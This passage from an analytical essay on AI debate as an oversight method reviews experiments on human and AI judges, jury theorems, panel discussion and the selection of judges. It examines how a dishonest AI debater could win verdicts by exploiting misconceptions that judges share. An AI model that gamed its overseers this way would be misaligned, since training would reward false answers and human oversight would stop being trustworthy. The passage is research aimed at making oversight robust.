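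The debate result is less impressive than its p-value suggests, because this group began below 50%. People who are guessing will drift toward 50% when they guess again, so some of the sixteen-point gain may not come from the arguments. In a sample of 92, the final 57.6% is also not clearly better than chance or than the 48.8% after consultancy. But Carro and colleagues ran two other experiments in which people judged the same kind of debate alone before discussing it with others. Across all 324 people, accuracy before any discussion rose from 48% to 59%. This makes it much more likely that debate helps, though the gain is closer to ten points than sixteen.

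Accuracy rose most among judges who were mistaken about the general topic, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while it rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who were right about it. Neither change is significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.163 and 1.0). The increase among mistaken judges would be significant if it were the only result tested, since 13 of the 45 switched to the true statement and 2 switched away from it. But they had more room to improve, and they still chose the false statement more often than the true one.

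Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate could correct the broader misconception. A separate group of 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, the new question was about an aircraft accident in 2000. To answer correctly, a judge had to accept that the aircraft was on a commercial passenger flight, not a test flight.

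Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the new one, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction). Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores, 57.6% and 58.4%, as a sign that the benefit transfers. But their confidence interval for the difference between those scores runs from −15 to +13 percentage points, so the data are compatible with both full transfer and very little.

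Judges with less initial confidence again seemed to benefit more from debate. Their accuracy rose by about four points more than that of confident judges, but the difference was not significant at any cutoff Carro and colleagues used to separate the two groups (p > 0.15), so this only weakly supports the pattern in the COVID-19 study. Confidence after the debate was more informative. People were correct in 74% of the judgments they made with a confidence of at least 75, compared with 61% of all judgments in the same sample.

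### Protecting right answers more than correcting wrong ones

The two studies used different topics, models and formats, but both show the same pattern when we separate judges by whether their first answer to the debated question was right. The figures below come from the counts and percentages each study reports.

| Study and method | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
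| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate did not correct more mistaken judges than consultancy did in either study. Its advantage came from judges who were already right, whom a wrong consultant could persuade to change their answer. Consultancy can correct mistaken judges because about half the time they hear an unopposed case for the truth, which succeeded 75% of the time in the COVID-19 study. In a debate, the same judges always hear the case for the truth, but they also hear a capable defense of the answer they already prefer. Debate helps judges who start out right because someone always defends the right answer.

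This makes the overall results less reassuring for training. When judges started with the wrong answer, the debater arguing for the false answer won 55% of the COVID-19 debates and 65% of the science debates. If every judge shared the mistake, training on their verdicts would reward the false answer.

The honest debater would lose most verdicts only if a mistake were widespread among the judges. At the rates in the COVID-19 study, the honest debater can expect to win most verdicts as long as fewer than about 87% of the judges start out wrong. The figure is about 73% in the science study, and about 69% for judges as confident as the top group in the COVID-19 study. On a divisive political question, where the public splits roughly in half, the honest debater would still win most verdicts, provided that developers recruit judges from both sides and that partisans are no more stubborn than these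 judges were. Misconceptions that nearly everyone shares are more dangerous, and they may be harder to notice because nobody is arguing about them.

The science judges were no easier to correct than the COVID-19 judges, although few people care deeply whether an American supersonic market existed in 1973. This suggests that an ordinary expectation can make a judge hard to correct even when identity and emotion are not involved. But the comparison is loose, because the COVID-19 judges could question the debaters while the science judges read a short transcript, and because Carro and colleagues wrote their false statements to fit what a mistaken judge already believed.

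### How strong were these views?

The skeptics in the COVID-19 study had strong opinions about the pandemic, but these barely affected their answers. Before the debates, they were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for mainstream judges. Some of the claims have little to do with what divides the two camps. For example, skeptics have no stake in whether flight allowed bats to evolve protection against viruses.

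The experiment therefore shows that people who hold contested views can judge debates on related facts about as well as others can. This suggests that people recruiting judges need not exclude anyone for their opinions. It is much weaker evidence of how a vaccine skeptic would judge a debate over whether vaccines work.

Carro and colleagues deliberately avoided the topics on which people have the strongest beliefs, such as politics, because these often have no agreed answer against which to score the judges. They also wanted to know whether debate works when beliefs are weak, where they thought it might be more effective. Experts did not check the study's statements, so a few of the answers treated as correct could be wrong or arguable.

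The debaters in both studies were ordinary chat models instructed to argue for a side. They had not been trained against these judges and had no information about the judges' beliefs, so neither study tests the tactics described in the previous section.

More recent research has not filled the gap. Liu and colleagues' October 2026 experiment on manipulative rhetoric used fictional detective stories. Two other 2026 studies recruited people based on their politics, but each participant interacted with a single chatbot, with no opposing debater.

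*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is biased against their party. In the transcripts, the pattern of people dismissing or arguing with the chatbot fitted motivated reasoning better than the other explanations the researchers considered. By contrast, the COVID-19 judges more often than not followed a consultant that contradicted them. This may be because nobody told them that the consultant belonged to the other side. If so, a debater that sounds like a political opponent could fail to convince a judge whom a neutral-sounding one would have convinced with the same evidence.

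*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) had people check facts with left- or right-leaning chatbots. When participants could choose their chatbot, which debate judges cannot do, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

Some partisan questions have definite answers, such as those in Thaler's study of political messages, so researchers could run the missing experiment. They could hold AI debates on similar questions before judges from both parties, choosing questions so that the truth favors each party equally often, and compare judges who began equally confident in a wrong answer. If those judges changed their minds less often when the truth was unwelcome to their own party, that would be evidence of motivated reasoning.

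## What happens when several judges discuss a debate together?

Developers could have several people judge each debate and discuss it before deciding. A panel can be right more often than its individual members, but only if they tend to make different mistakes. Judges who share a misconception, or talk each other into one, are a like-minded group within the oversight process.

### When a majority does better than its members

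The classic argument for panels is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose each judge is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, so that knowing one judge has made a mistake doesn't help to predict whether another will. A panel of three reaches the right verdict if all three judges are right or exactly two are. The probability of this is:

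p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.6, this gives 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so the panel of three is right 64.8% of the time, and a panel of seven 71.0%. With p = 0.4, the figures fall to 35.2% and 29.0%. As panels grow, the chance of a correct majority approaches 100% if p is above 0.5 and 0% if p is below it, as in the first section's example of 101 judges.

Judges who share beliefs tend to be wrong on the same questions. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right on three quarters of questions, but a shared misconception lowers this to 30% on the other quarter. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall. The table compares majority votes by these judges with majority votes by judges whose errors are independent.

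| Number of judges | Independent errors | Shared misconception on a quarter of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.2% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 68.7% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

The difference is barely visible with three judges. A panel of 101 is right on nearly all ordinary questions but wrong on nearly all those where the misconception applies.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the theorem's two assumptions, that voters are competent and that they are independent, are in fundamental tension. The example shows one form of this tension. If we take all the questions together, the judges are competent but their errors are correlated. If we take each kind of question separately, their errors are independent, but the judges are not competent on one kind.

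Correlated errors can remove almost all the benefit of voting. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small AI models mark solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems, given the correct answers. The best five models were each right 88% to 90% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right about 97% of the time. Voting added only 0.06 percentage points, so the models must have failed on mostly the same solutions. This may be partly because all five came from just two model families.

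### One transcript, many readers

Debate judges would make correlated errors even if they shared no beliefs, because they all read the same transcript. Dietrich and List (2004) analyze this situation for courtroom juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too.

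In their model, evidence is misleading if an ideal reader, who interprets it as well as anyone could, would still reach the wrong verdict. Let m be the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and R the probability that a majority interprets it as the ideal reader would. The majority can be right by interpreting good evidence well or by misinterpreting misleading evidence:

mR + (1 − m)(1 − R)

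Suppose an ideal reader would pick the true answer in 80% of debates, and each judge has a 70% chance of agreeing with that reader. One judge is then right 62% of the time, a panel of three 67%, and a panel of seven 72%. As the panel grows, its chance of agreeing with the ideal reader approaches 100%, so its accuracy approaches 80%. It can't go higher, because adding judges doesn't supply the arguments that the honest debater failed to make.

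In a trial, evidence may be misleading through bad luck, as in Dietrich and List's example of wind carrying an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. In a debate, one of the two debaters is trying to mislead the judge, so m depends partly on how skilled the debaters are.

The ceiling also assumes that each judge is more likely than not to interpret any given piece of evidence correctly. A shared misconception can make this assumption false. If everyone on the panel is sure that snow means north, most of them may misread a transcript that an ideal reader would find clear, and a larger panel would then do worse.

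### What discussion could change

Discussion can improve judges' opinions, while voting only counts them. One judge may notice that a debater never answered an objection, or may know something relevant, and tell the others. But judges who have read the same transcript have less to tell each other than people who arrive with different information.

Discussion can also make judges copy each other. Suppose one member of a large panel is especially forceful. Each of the others adopts that member's answer with probability f, and otherwise votes independently and is right with probability p. If the forceful member is wrong, the majority will be wrong when f is above 1 − 1/(2p), the same threshold as for judges who sometimes follow a shared false belief.

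Above that threshold, which is only one sixth when p = 0.6, a very large panel reaches the same verdict as the forceful member. If that member is also right 60% of the time, a panel of hundreds is no more accurate than a single judge.

### Human panels: voting helped, discussion did not

Carro and colleagues tested both voting and discussion in their 2026 experiments on unfamiliar science. To test voting, they took 216 people who had each judged a debate alone, sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes.

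The majority was right in 31 of the 72 groups (43.1%) before the debate and in 45 (62.5%) afterwards. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to the votes of more confident judges, the figures were 33 (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%). Both gains were significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028).

Much of the difference between these 19-point gains and the roughly ten points that individual judges gained is arithmetic. A majority vote exaggerates any departure from 50%, so it makes a group of poor judges look worse and a group of fair judges look better. Individual judges were right 59% of the time after the debate, and Condorcet's formula turns 59% into about 63% for a panel of three, almost exactly the observed 62.5%. Voting probably helps, but by about four points over a single judge, and 72 groups are too few to measure such a small benefit.

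Voting also widened the gap between people with true and false beliefs about the general topic. After the debate, individual judges with true beliefs were right about 70% of the time, and those with false beliefs about 44%. The majority vote was correct in 30 of 36 groups (83%) where most members had the right general belief, and in 15 of 36 (42%) where most had the wrong one. The debate had made both kinds of group more accurate, though neither improvement was significant by itself.

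A single judge with a different belief can matter a lot in such a small panel. Based on the individual rates, and assuming independent votes, three judges with the wrong general belief would favor the honest debater 41% of the time. Replacing one of them with a judge who has the right belief would raise this to 54%, even though most of the panel would still start out mistaken.

In the discussion experiment, 127 people judged a debate alone and then joined an online chat room with other judges. Each room had two to four judges and a neutral coordinator, who encouraged everyone to take part and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. Before the debate, 52.0% of the judges were right. After it, 63.0% were right, a gain that was not significant after correction (p = 0.118). After the discussion, 62.2% were right (p = 1.0 for the change).

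Eighty people chose the true statement before the discussion and 79 chose it afterward. Six switched to it, seven switched away from it, and the other 114 kept their answers. The discussion may have changed so few answers because people had no new information to share. Everyone in a room had read the same short debate and had agreed not to look anything up.

Average confidence nevertheless rose from 66 to 71 during the discussion. This resembles earlier findings on like-minded groups, in which people often became more certain without becoming more accurate. But Carro and colleagues did not compare like-minded groups with mixed ones. Discussion might have helped mixed groups and harmed like-minded ones, and the average would look the same.

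In another test, each of 105 people shared a room with two AI judges, one arguing for each statement, so that everyone would hear both sides again. The share who were right rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 1.0), while average confidence among all participants rose from 71 to 76.

### Should confident judges count for more?

In principle, more accurate judges should get more weight. If votes are independent, the best weight for each vote is the natural logarithm of the judge's odds of being right. A judge who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 and a weight of 2.20, while one who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 and a weight of 0.41. One judge with 90% accuracy should therefore outvote five with 60% accuracy.

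Stated confidence is only a rough substitute for these odds. People who were more confident after a debate tended to be right more often, as the previous section described, which is why weighting votes by confidence might work. But weighted voting beat ordinary voting by just two groups out of 72, and it was already two groups ahead before the debate, so the result is no real evidence that weighting made better use of the debate.

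Confidence weighting is riskiest when a misconception is both common and firmly held, because the judges who are most wrong may be the most confident. Carro and colleagues found this problem in AI judges they had instructed to hold a false belief. The judges were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and their confidence depended much more on the belief they had been given than on the truth.

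AISI lists confidence weighting as an open question for human supervision and distinguishes two versions. Developers could give less weight to verdicts that a judge was unsure about, or less weight to judges whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. The second version would deal with people who are confident about everything, but this requires a record of each judge's past verdicts on questions with known answers. The science experiments could not test the second version because each person judged only one debate.

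If discussion makes judges more confident without making them more accurate, their confidence before the discussion is probably a better guide to whether they are right than their confidence afterward.

### AI panels: minorities gave way

The experiments with AI judges show in more detail what happens during discussion, though people may not behave the same way. Carro and colleagues gave each AI judge a true or false belief about the general topic and told it to respond from that perspective. They built panels of three or seven judges in which one side outnumbered the other by one. The judges read a debate, gave their verdicts, exchanged arguments and decided again.

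Some panels consisted only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. Others mixed five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each judge on these panels had an assigned demographic profile. The table shows the average percentage of right answers at each stage. The last row is for the panel's verdict, and the other rows are for individual judges.

| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
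|---|---|---|---|
| One model, three judges | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| One model, seven judges | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Mixed, three judges | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Mixed, seven judges | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |
| One model, three judges, forced to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

Average accuracy in single-model panels stayed nearly flat because two large shifts cancelled out. In the three-judge panels, the debate pushed judges further toward their initial beliefs. Accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges who started with a true belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those who started with a false one. The same pattern appeared in every kind of panel, although only 4 of the 14 tests were significant after correction. Discussion then reversed this shift, lowering accuracy to 84.7% in the true-belief group and raising it to 15.3% in the false-belief group. Both changes were clearly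 significant.

During discussion, the judges mostly moved toward the majority, whichever side it was on, so their changes don't show that discussion made them more reasonable. In the three-judge panels, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority (p < 0.001).

In single-model panels, judges in a correct minority gave way more often than judges in a mistaken one (25.8% versus 17.7% with three judges, and 16.5% versus 8.6% with seven). Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect views may be more persuasive when the two sides are otherwise equal, which would be a problem for debate. But the difference was not significant in the tests they report for three-judge panels (p = 0.55), and the judges given a false belief may have stuck to their instructions more firmly. This result is too weak to count against the hypothesis that lying is harder.

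Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, with correct minorities giving way less often than mistaken ones. With three judges, correct minorities gave way 18.7% of the time and mistaken ones 25.8%. With seven, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. The difference between mixed and single-model panels was statistically significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21).

Discussion made the seven-judge mixed panels six points more accurate (p = 0.006). The three-judge mixed panels gained under four points, which was not significant after correction (p = 0.10), and the single-model panels had small losses that were also not significant. The seven-judge mixed panels had lost three points during the debate, though not significantly, so they finished three points above where they had started.

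Every panel in the experiment included judges with each belief, in nearly equal numbers. This was true even of the single-model panels, whose members were all copies of one model. Because no panel was like-minded, the experiment could not show whether varied opinions make discussion work, or whether like-minded judges would move further toward the view they shared.

The mixed panels also varied both the models and their demographic profiles, so either difference could explain why they did better. A third possibility is that some of their members were more accurate to begin with. Without any assigned belief, two of the models in the mixed panels answered correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with 85% for Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers could test this by running single-model panels with each of the five models and comparing their average with the mixed panels.

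### Forcing a verdict

Panels did worst when all three judges had to agree. Their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion (p = 0.022), and they ended up significantly less accurate than panels that voted or discussed without having to agree. Under this rule, 53.8% of judges in the minority switched, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority.

Most of the loss came from panels where a majority held the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, even though following the majority should have helped them. Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in about 4% of panels. This scoring rule could account for up to four of the five points lost overall. Even if all of those panels had been right, panels forced to agree would still have finished last.

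Forcing judges to agree has another drawback for training. If a panel votes two to one for the false answer, developers can still give the honest debater a third of the reward. If the dissenting judge then gives in, the honest debater gets nothing, and the verdict looks as secure as one that all the judges supported from the start.

Voting without discussion gave slightly better results, but debate did not significantly improve them. Three-judge panels went from 50.5% to 53.8% with ordinary voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% with confidence weighting (p = 1.0 for both). Larger panels did not do significantly better either.

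Laddha and colleagues also found that discussion lowered accuracy in every configuration they tried, when three small models criticized each other's verdicts for up to five rounds. The models were marking answers rather than weighing two sides of a debate, so the result is only loosely comparable, but it is another reason not to assume that discussion improves AI judges' verdicts.

### Like-minded and mixed juries

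Research on mock juries fills part of the gap because it compares like-minded groups with mixed ones. Mock trials also resemble debate, since jurors hear two opposing sides and then decide. Psychologists create the bias by showing people slanted news about the case before the trial.

In *Keep your Bias to Yourself*, Ruva and Guenther (2017) studied deliberation among 648 mock jurors on 126 juries. On some juries, everyone had seen the same kind of news, while on others the jurors had seen different kinds, and some had seen only irrelevant stories. Juries whose members had seen differently slanted news could reach less biased decisions than juries whose members had all seen the same slant. However, bias could also spread during deliberation to jurors who had not seen the slanted news.

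Deliberating with people of a different bias had little or no effect on how jurors interpreted the evidence or on their memory errors. Ruva and Guenther's mixed juries may therefore have reached fairer decisions because opposite biases balanced out, without anyone correcting their own. A debate panel could benefit in the same way, but only if developers knew which beliefs needed balancing, which is easier to know for a political dispute than for a misconception nobody has noticed.

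Ruva and Coy (2020), in *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me*, ran a similar experiment with 495 people on 96 juries. They conclude that deliberation can increase bias on like-minded juries and spread it on mixed ones, depending on the case and on which side the news favored. In their mixed juries, jurors who had seen news against the prosecution passed their bias to jurors who had seen none. Temple Law quotes their advice that courts in high-profile cases should not rely on deliberation to correct such bias.

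Recordings of jury deliberations help explain why deliberation is unreliable. Ruva, Diaz Ortega and O'Grady (2022), in *What Drives a Jury's Deliberation?*, studied 63 deliberations involving 333 jurors. Juries that had all seen news hostile to the defendant discussed the trial evidence in ways that favored the prosecution, and juries that had all seen news hostile to the victim favored the defense. The slant also appeared on juries where only some members had seen the news. Mixing the juries did not make jurors correct each other's references to the news more often or more effectively. Ruva and colleagues think this is because jurors had already taken in the evidence in a biased way and sometimes confused the news with what they had heard at the trial.

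These studies measure which way verdicts lean, not whether they are correct, so they cannot show how often a like-minded panel would pick the wrong debater. They do make it less plausible that judges who share a bias will talk each other out of it.

### Many small discussions

The most encouraging evidence for discussion comes from a very different setting. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then spent one minute agreeing on an answer in groups of five, then answered alone again.

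The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's independent answers. Having a second try does not explain this, because on questions the groups had not discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%. In a later laboratory experiment with 100 students, Navajas and colleagues found the same advantage for four groups, and the students reported that they had reached agreement mostly by sharing arguments.

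However, one group's answer was no better than the average of five independent answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of ten independent ones. Discussion made answers within a group more alike but increased the differences between groups. Suppose four groups estimate the height of the tower, which is about 330 meters, at 250, 290, 360 and 400 meters. Each estimate is off by at least 30 meters, but their average is 325. The groups' errors can cancel like this only if the groups do not influence each other.

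Debate panels could use the same structure, with several small groups discussing a debate separately and each casting one vote. But they would lose part of the benefit, because a slightly wrong group and a badly wrong group cast the same vote when choosing between two answers, which leaves no high and low estimates to average out. The groups in Buenos Aires also answered general-knowledge questions, which rarely involve strong convictions, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

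If nine independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right 73.3% of the time. If we split them into three groups of three, let each group vote without discussion, and take the majority of the three results, the figure falls to 71.6%. Each group's verdict is right 64.8% of the time, and discussion would have to raise this to just over 66% to make up the loss. That is a small improvement, but the human judges in the science experiments were slightly less accurate after discussion than before.

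## Can better judges be selected or trained?

Developers could also try to improve the individual judges, whether or not they use a panel. A record of correct verdicts is probably the best basis for choosing judges. But measuring a judge's accuracy takes many debates, and no experiment has yet shown that skill at judging debates carries over to new subjects. Screening people by their opinions looks less promising.

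### From superforecasters to superjudges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* compares judging debates with forecasting. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, whereas merely lucky forecasters would have fallen back toward the average. Their success came partly from particular methods, and they improved with practice and did even better in teams. Brief training in probability also helped forecasters in general, and the benefit was still measurable one to two years later.

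Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges" who judge well enough to make honesty the best way to win a debate. For this to work, people must differ in judging skill, and the skill must carry over from one subject to another. The ability to evaluate an argument might carry over even though knowledge often doesn't.

The analogy is imperfect because training rewards debaters for finding whatever misleads their judges, while world events rarely change in ways that exploit forecasters' errors. A judge who did well against last year's debaters might do badly against new ones trained on that judge's verdicts, so developers would have to keep testing their superjudges against current debaters.

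### How much do judges differ?

Judges in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues were right 84% of the time on average. Each judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, and the best two made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates. If every judge had an 84% chance of being right, the chance that two judges chosen in advance would get all 36 right is about 1 in 500. But these two were singled out because of their scores. If eight equally good judges had each heard 18 debates, the chance of at least two perfect records would be about 4%. The judges probably did differ in skill, but by less than the gaps in their scores.

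Recchia and colleagues found smaller differences between people when they checked the answers of a single AI adviser. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on surgery, two areas of law, and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw the adviser's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching it online, and then stated how likely each answer was to be right. The standard deviation between people was 0.29 in log-odds, compared with 0.85 between questions. If a typical participant gave the right answer a 77% chance, someone one standard deviation better would give it 82%. The typical participant would give the right answer an 89% chance on a question one standard deviation easier.

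Experience in law, medicine or invented languages made no clear difference. All the participants had already completed a shorter version of the task, which may have screened out some of the weakest performers. Still, if debates resemble this task, developers may gain more from choosing questions that people can judge than from choosing better judges.

### Screening out people with a stake or a strong view

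People with a financial stake are easy to identify and exclude. Opinions are harder to screen for, as courts have found when selecting juries.

In *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict* (1978), Hans Zeisel and Shari Diamond studied 12 criminal trials in an American federal court. They asked the people whom lawyers had removed from the jury to stay, watch the trial and give their own verdicts. The lawyers were inconsistent at identifying jurors who would vote against them.

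Asking people whether they can be fair is not a reliable way to select judges. Moran and Cutler (1991), in *The Prejudicial Impact of Pretrial Publicity*, surveyed potential jurors about cases that had been in the news. Those who knew more about a case were more inclined to think the defendant guilty, but they were about as likely as the others to say they could be impartial.

In the COVID-19 debates run by Rahman and colleagues, excluding every skeptical judge would have raised accuracy after debate only from 70.1% to 71.1%. In the science debates run by Carro and colleagues, judges with a false belief about the general topic did much worse than the others, so excluding them would have helped more. But developers can exclude people for false beliefs only if they know which beliefs are false.

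A judge's general opinions are also an imperfect guide to their views on a particular question. Before the science debates, people's choice between two specific statements matched their view of the general topic 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who seems neutral about nuclear power may firmly believe something false about how a reactor works. Developers would therefore need to ask judges for their views on each new question, as experimenters do, instead of certifying them as neutral once.

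Screening can also bias the pool of judges toward the developers' own view. Suppose the public is evenly split on a question and the developers hold the mistaken view. At the rates in the COVID-19 study, a randomly chosen judge would pick the honest debater about 65% of the time. If the developers screened out everyone who disagreed with them as biased, this would fall to 45%, and training would favor the false answer.

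### Reasoning tests and open-mindedness

Developers could instead select people who reason well. But someone who reasons well may also be good at defending a mistaken belief.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* by giving 1,111 Americans a small table of results to interpret. In one version, 223 of 298 patients who used a skin cream got better, as did 107 of 128 who did not use it. The recovery rate was lower with the cream (75%) than without it (84%), but the cream looks effective if you compare only 223 with 107. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime.

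People with better numerical skills did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, their skills helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so left and right were furthest apart among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues suggest that people accept the obvious reading if they like it and do the harder calculation if they don't.

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) later cast doubt on this. The two studies disagree about whether numeracy makes political bias worse, but neither suggests that it reduces the bias. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) similarly reports that general intelligence has little to do with how strongly people favor their own side. A reasoning test could still help find judges who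 can follow a technical argument, but it is unlikely to screen out biased ones.

Open-mindedness scales address the problem more directly. People rate how far they agree, for example, that one should consider evidence against one's beliefs. In *The Role of Actively Open-Minded Thinking in Information Acquisition, Accuracy, and Calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) found that people with higher scores gathered more information before making an estimate and were more accurate. Gathering more information might help judges who can question the debaters, but it is less clearly useful when everyone reads the same transcript. Applicants for a paid job could also easily guess which answers the employer wants.

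### A track record on questions with known answers

A more direct approach is to have candidates judge debates whose answers the developers already know. This measures the skill itself, but it takes a lot of testing. If half of the candidates are right in 70% of debates and the other half in 60%, hiring everyone who gets at least 14 of 20 test debates right would admit 61% of the better candidates and 25% of the others. Average accuracy would rise only from 65% to 67%. With 100 test debates and a pass mark of 65, it would rise to about 68%. At about 11 minutes per debate, the length of a session in the COVID-19 study, each candidate would need about 18 hours to judge 100 debates.

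The choice of test questions matters too. An earlier section described two judges who were both right 80% of the time, one by weighing the arguments and the other mostly by voting for beliefs that happened to be true. They would score the same on an ordinary test. If developers chose questions so that each candidate started out wrong on half of them, the first judge would still score 80%, but the second would score 56%.

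A test can also reward people for trusting the AI. Recchia and colleagues tested 106 freelancers, who averaged 73% or 74%, slightly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave. Test debates should therefore not reveal which answer the model prefers.

### When nobody knows the answer

Developers want to use debate on questions whose answers they don't know. As Irving and Askell point out, if developers had a source of true answers, they could train AI systems on it directly. They propose starting with subjects where the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't, then moving to harder questions. This relies on judging skill carrying over from one subject to another. A simple test would be to rank judges on debates about medicine and see whether the top group still beats the rest on debates about law.

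Irving and Askell would prefer filters for judges that work without known answers. They suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people given more time, or experts. They also warn that good filters may not exist and that a filter could introduce its own bias.

Selecting judges by how often they agree with the majority can remove the better ones. In the large panel from the previous section, members are right 70% of the time on most questions but only 30% of the time on the quarter where they share a misconception. The majority is therefore almost always wrong on that quarter and almost always right on the rest. A typical member is right 60% of the time overall and agrees with the majority 70% of the time. A judge without the misconception, who is right 70% of the time on all questions, agrees with the majority only 60% of the time.

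Giving people more time avoids this problem, but a person with a mistaken belief may spend the extra time defending it. Longer judging also produces fewer verdicts for training, and AISI lists whether this trade-off is worthwhile as an open question.

### AI models as judges

AI models can judge thousands of debates quickly, so building a track record for them is much easier than for people. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges and 507 from people. It is harder to establish whether the models are good judges, because they may know the answer before the debate starts.

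Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge COVID-19 debates while role-playing individual human participants from their study. Each persona included the person's age, education, politics and answers to 13 questions about the pandemic. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. Knowing the judge's beliefs did not let the debaters make verdicts less accurate, but they had not been trained to exploit that information.

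The personas did not make GPT-4o agree with the participants more often. It agreed with the person it was imitating on 66% of debate verdicts, compared with 68% when it had no persona. Two judges as accurate as GPT-4o and the participants would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. It is unclear why the personas raised accuracy. The researchers had matched claims to the survey questions, so a participant's answers may sometimes have given the model a useful hint, but a skeptic's answers could equally have misled it.

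Carro and colleagues measured how AI judges' answers changed during a debate. They tested each model without an assigned belief and with a true or false one, like the AI judges on their panels. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after the debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief (half true, half false) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
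| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant, and all three were gains. GPT-5.2 improved without an assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with one. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro had a false belief, it was still right only 20% of the time after the debate, up from 4% before. None of the three small open-source models improved significantly in any condition, and the accuracy of one, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% without an assigned belief.

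These results conflict less with Rahman's than they first appear to. Rahman and colleagues compared the final accuracy of models and people. By that measure, the five models in the table also beat the human science judges when the models had no assigned belief. But these models would have been more accurate than the human judges even without a debate. Across all the models that Carro and colleagues tested without an assigned belief, accuracy before the debate averaged 79.6%, compared with 48.5% for people. The models' training data probably included the facts, and GPT-4o's probably included a lot about COVID-19 too.

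The assigned beliefs also worked differently in the two studies. The false statements in the science debates fitted the false general belief, so playing the part could lead a model to ignore its knowledge. Most of the COVID-19 claims were less closely tied to a persona's general outlook, so GPT-4o could stay in character and still use its knowledge. Carro and colleagues suggest that the assigned beliefs overrode the models' knowledge to different degrees in their study and Rahman's. Their instructions may have added to the difficulty by telling judges both to keep to a perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

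They also suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why debate helped the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, who could not see the story. However, the gains in the table are small partly because the models had little room to improve. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 eliminated about 37% of its errors, while the 92 people who judged a science debate alone eliminated about 28% of theirs.

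Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that an AI judge might answer from memory instead of from the debate. The debaters would then learn little from its verdicts, and a high score would not show how well it judges questions beyond its knowledge. Developers should therefore choose AI judges by how much they learn from debates about facts they can't already know, such as the contents of a newly written story.

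### Training and feedback

Irving and Askell list practice, peer review, tournaments and argument mapping, which means drawing out the structure of an argument, as possible ways to train judges. Michael and colleagues used practice and feedback. They told judges the right answer after every debate and ranked them on a leaderboard, using this score:

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds requested)

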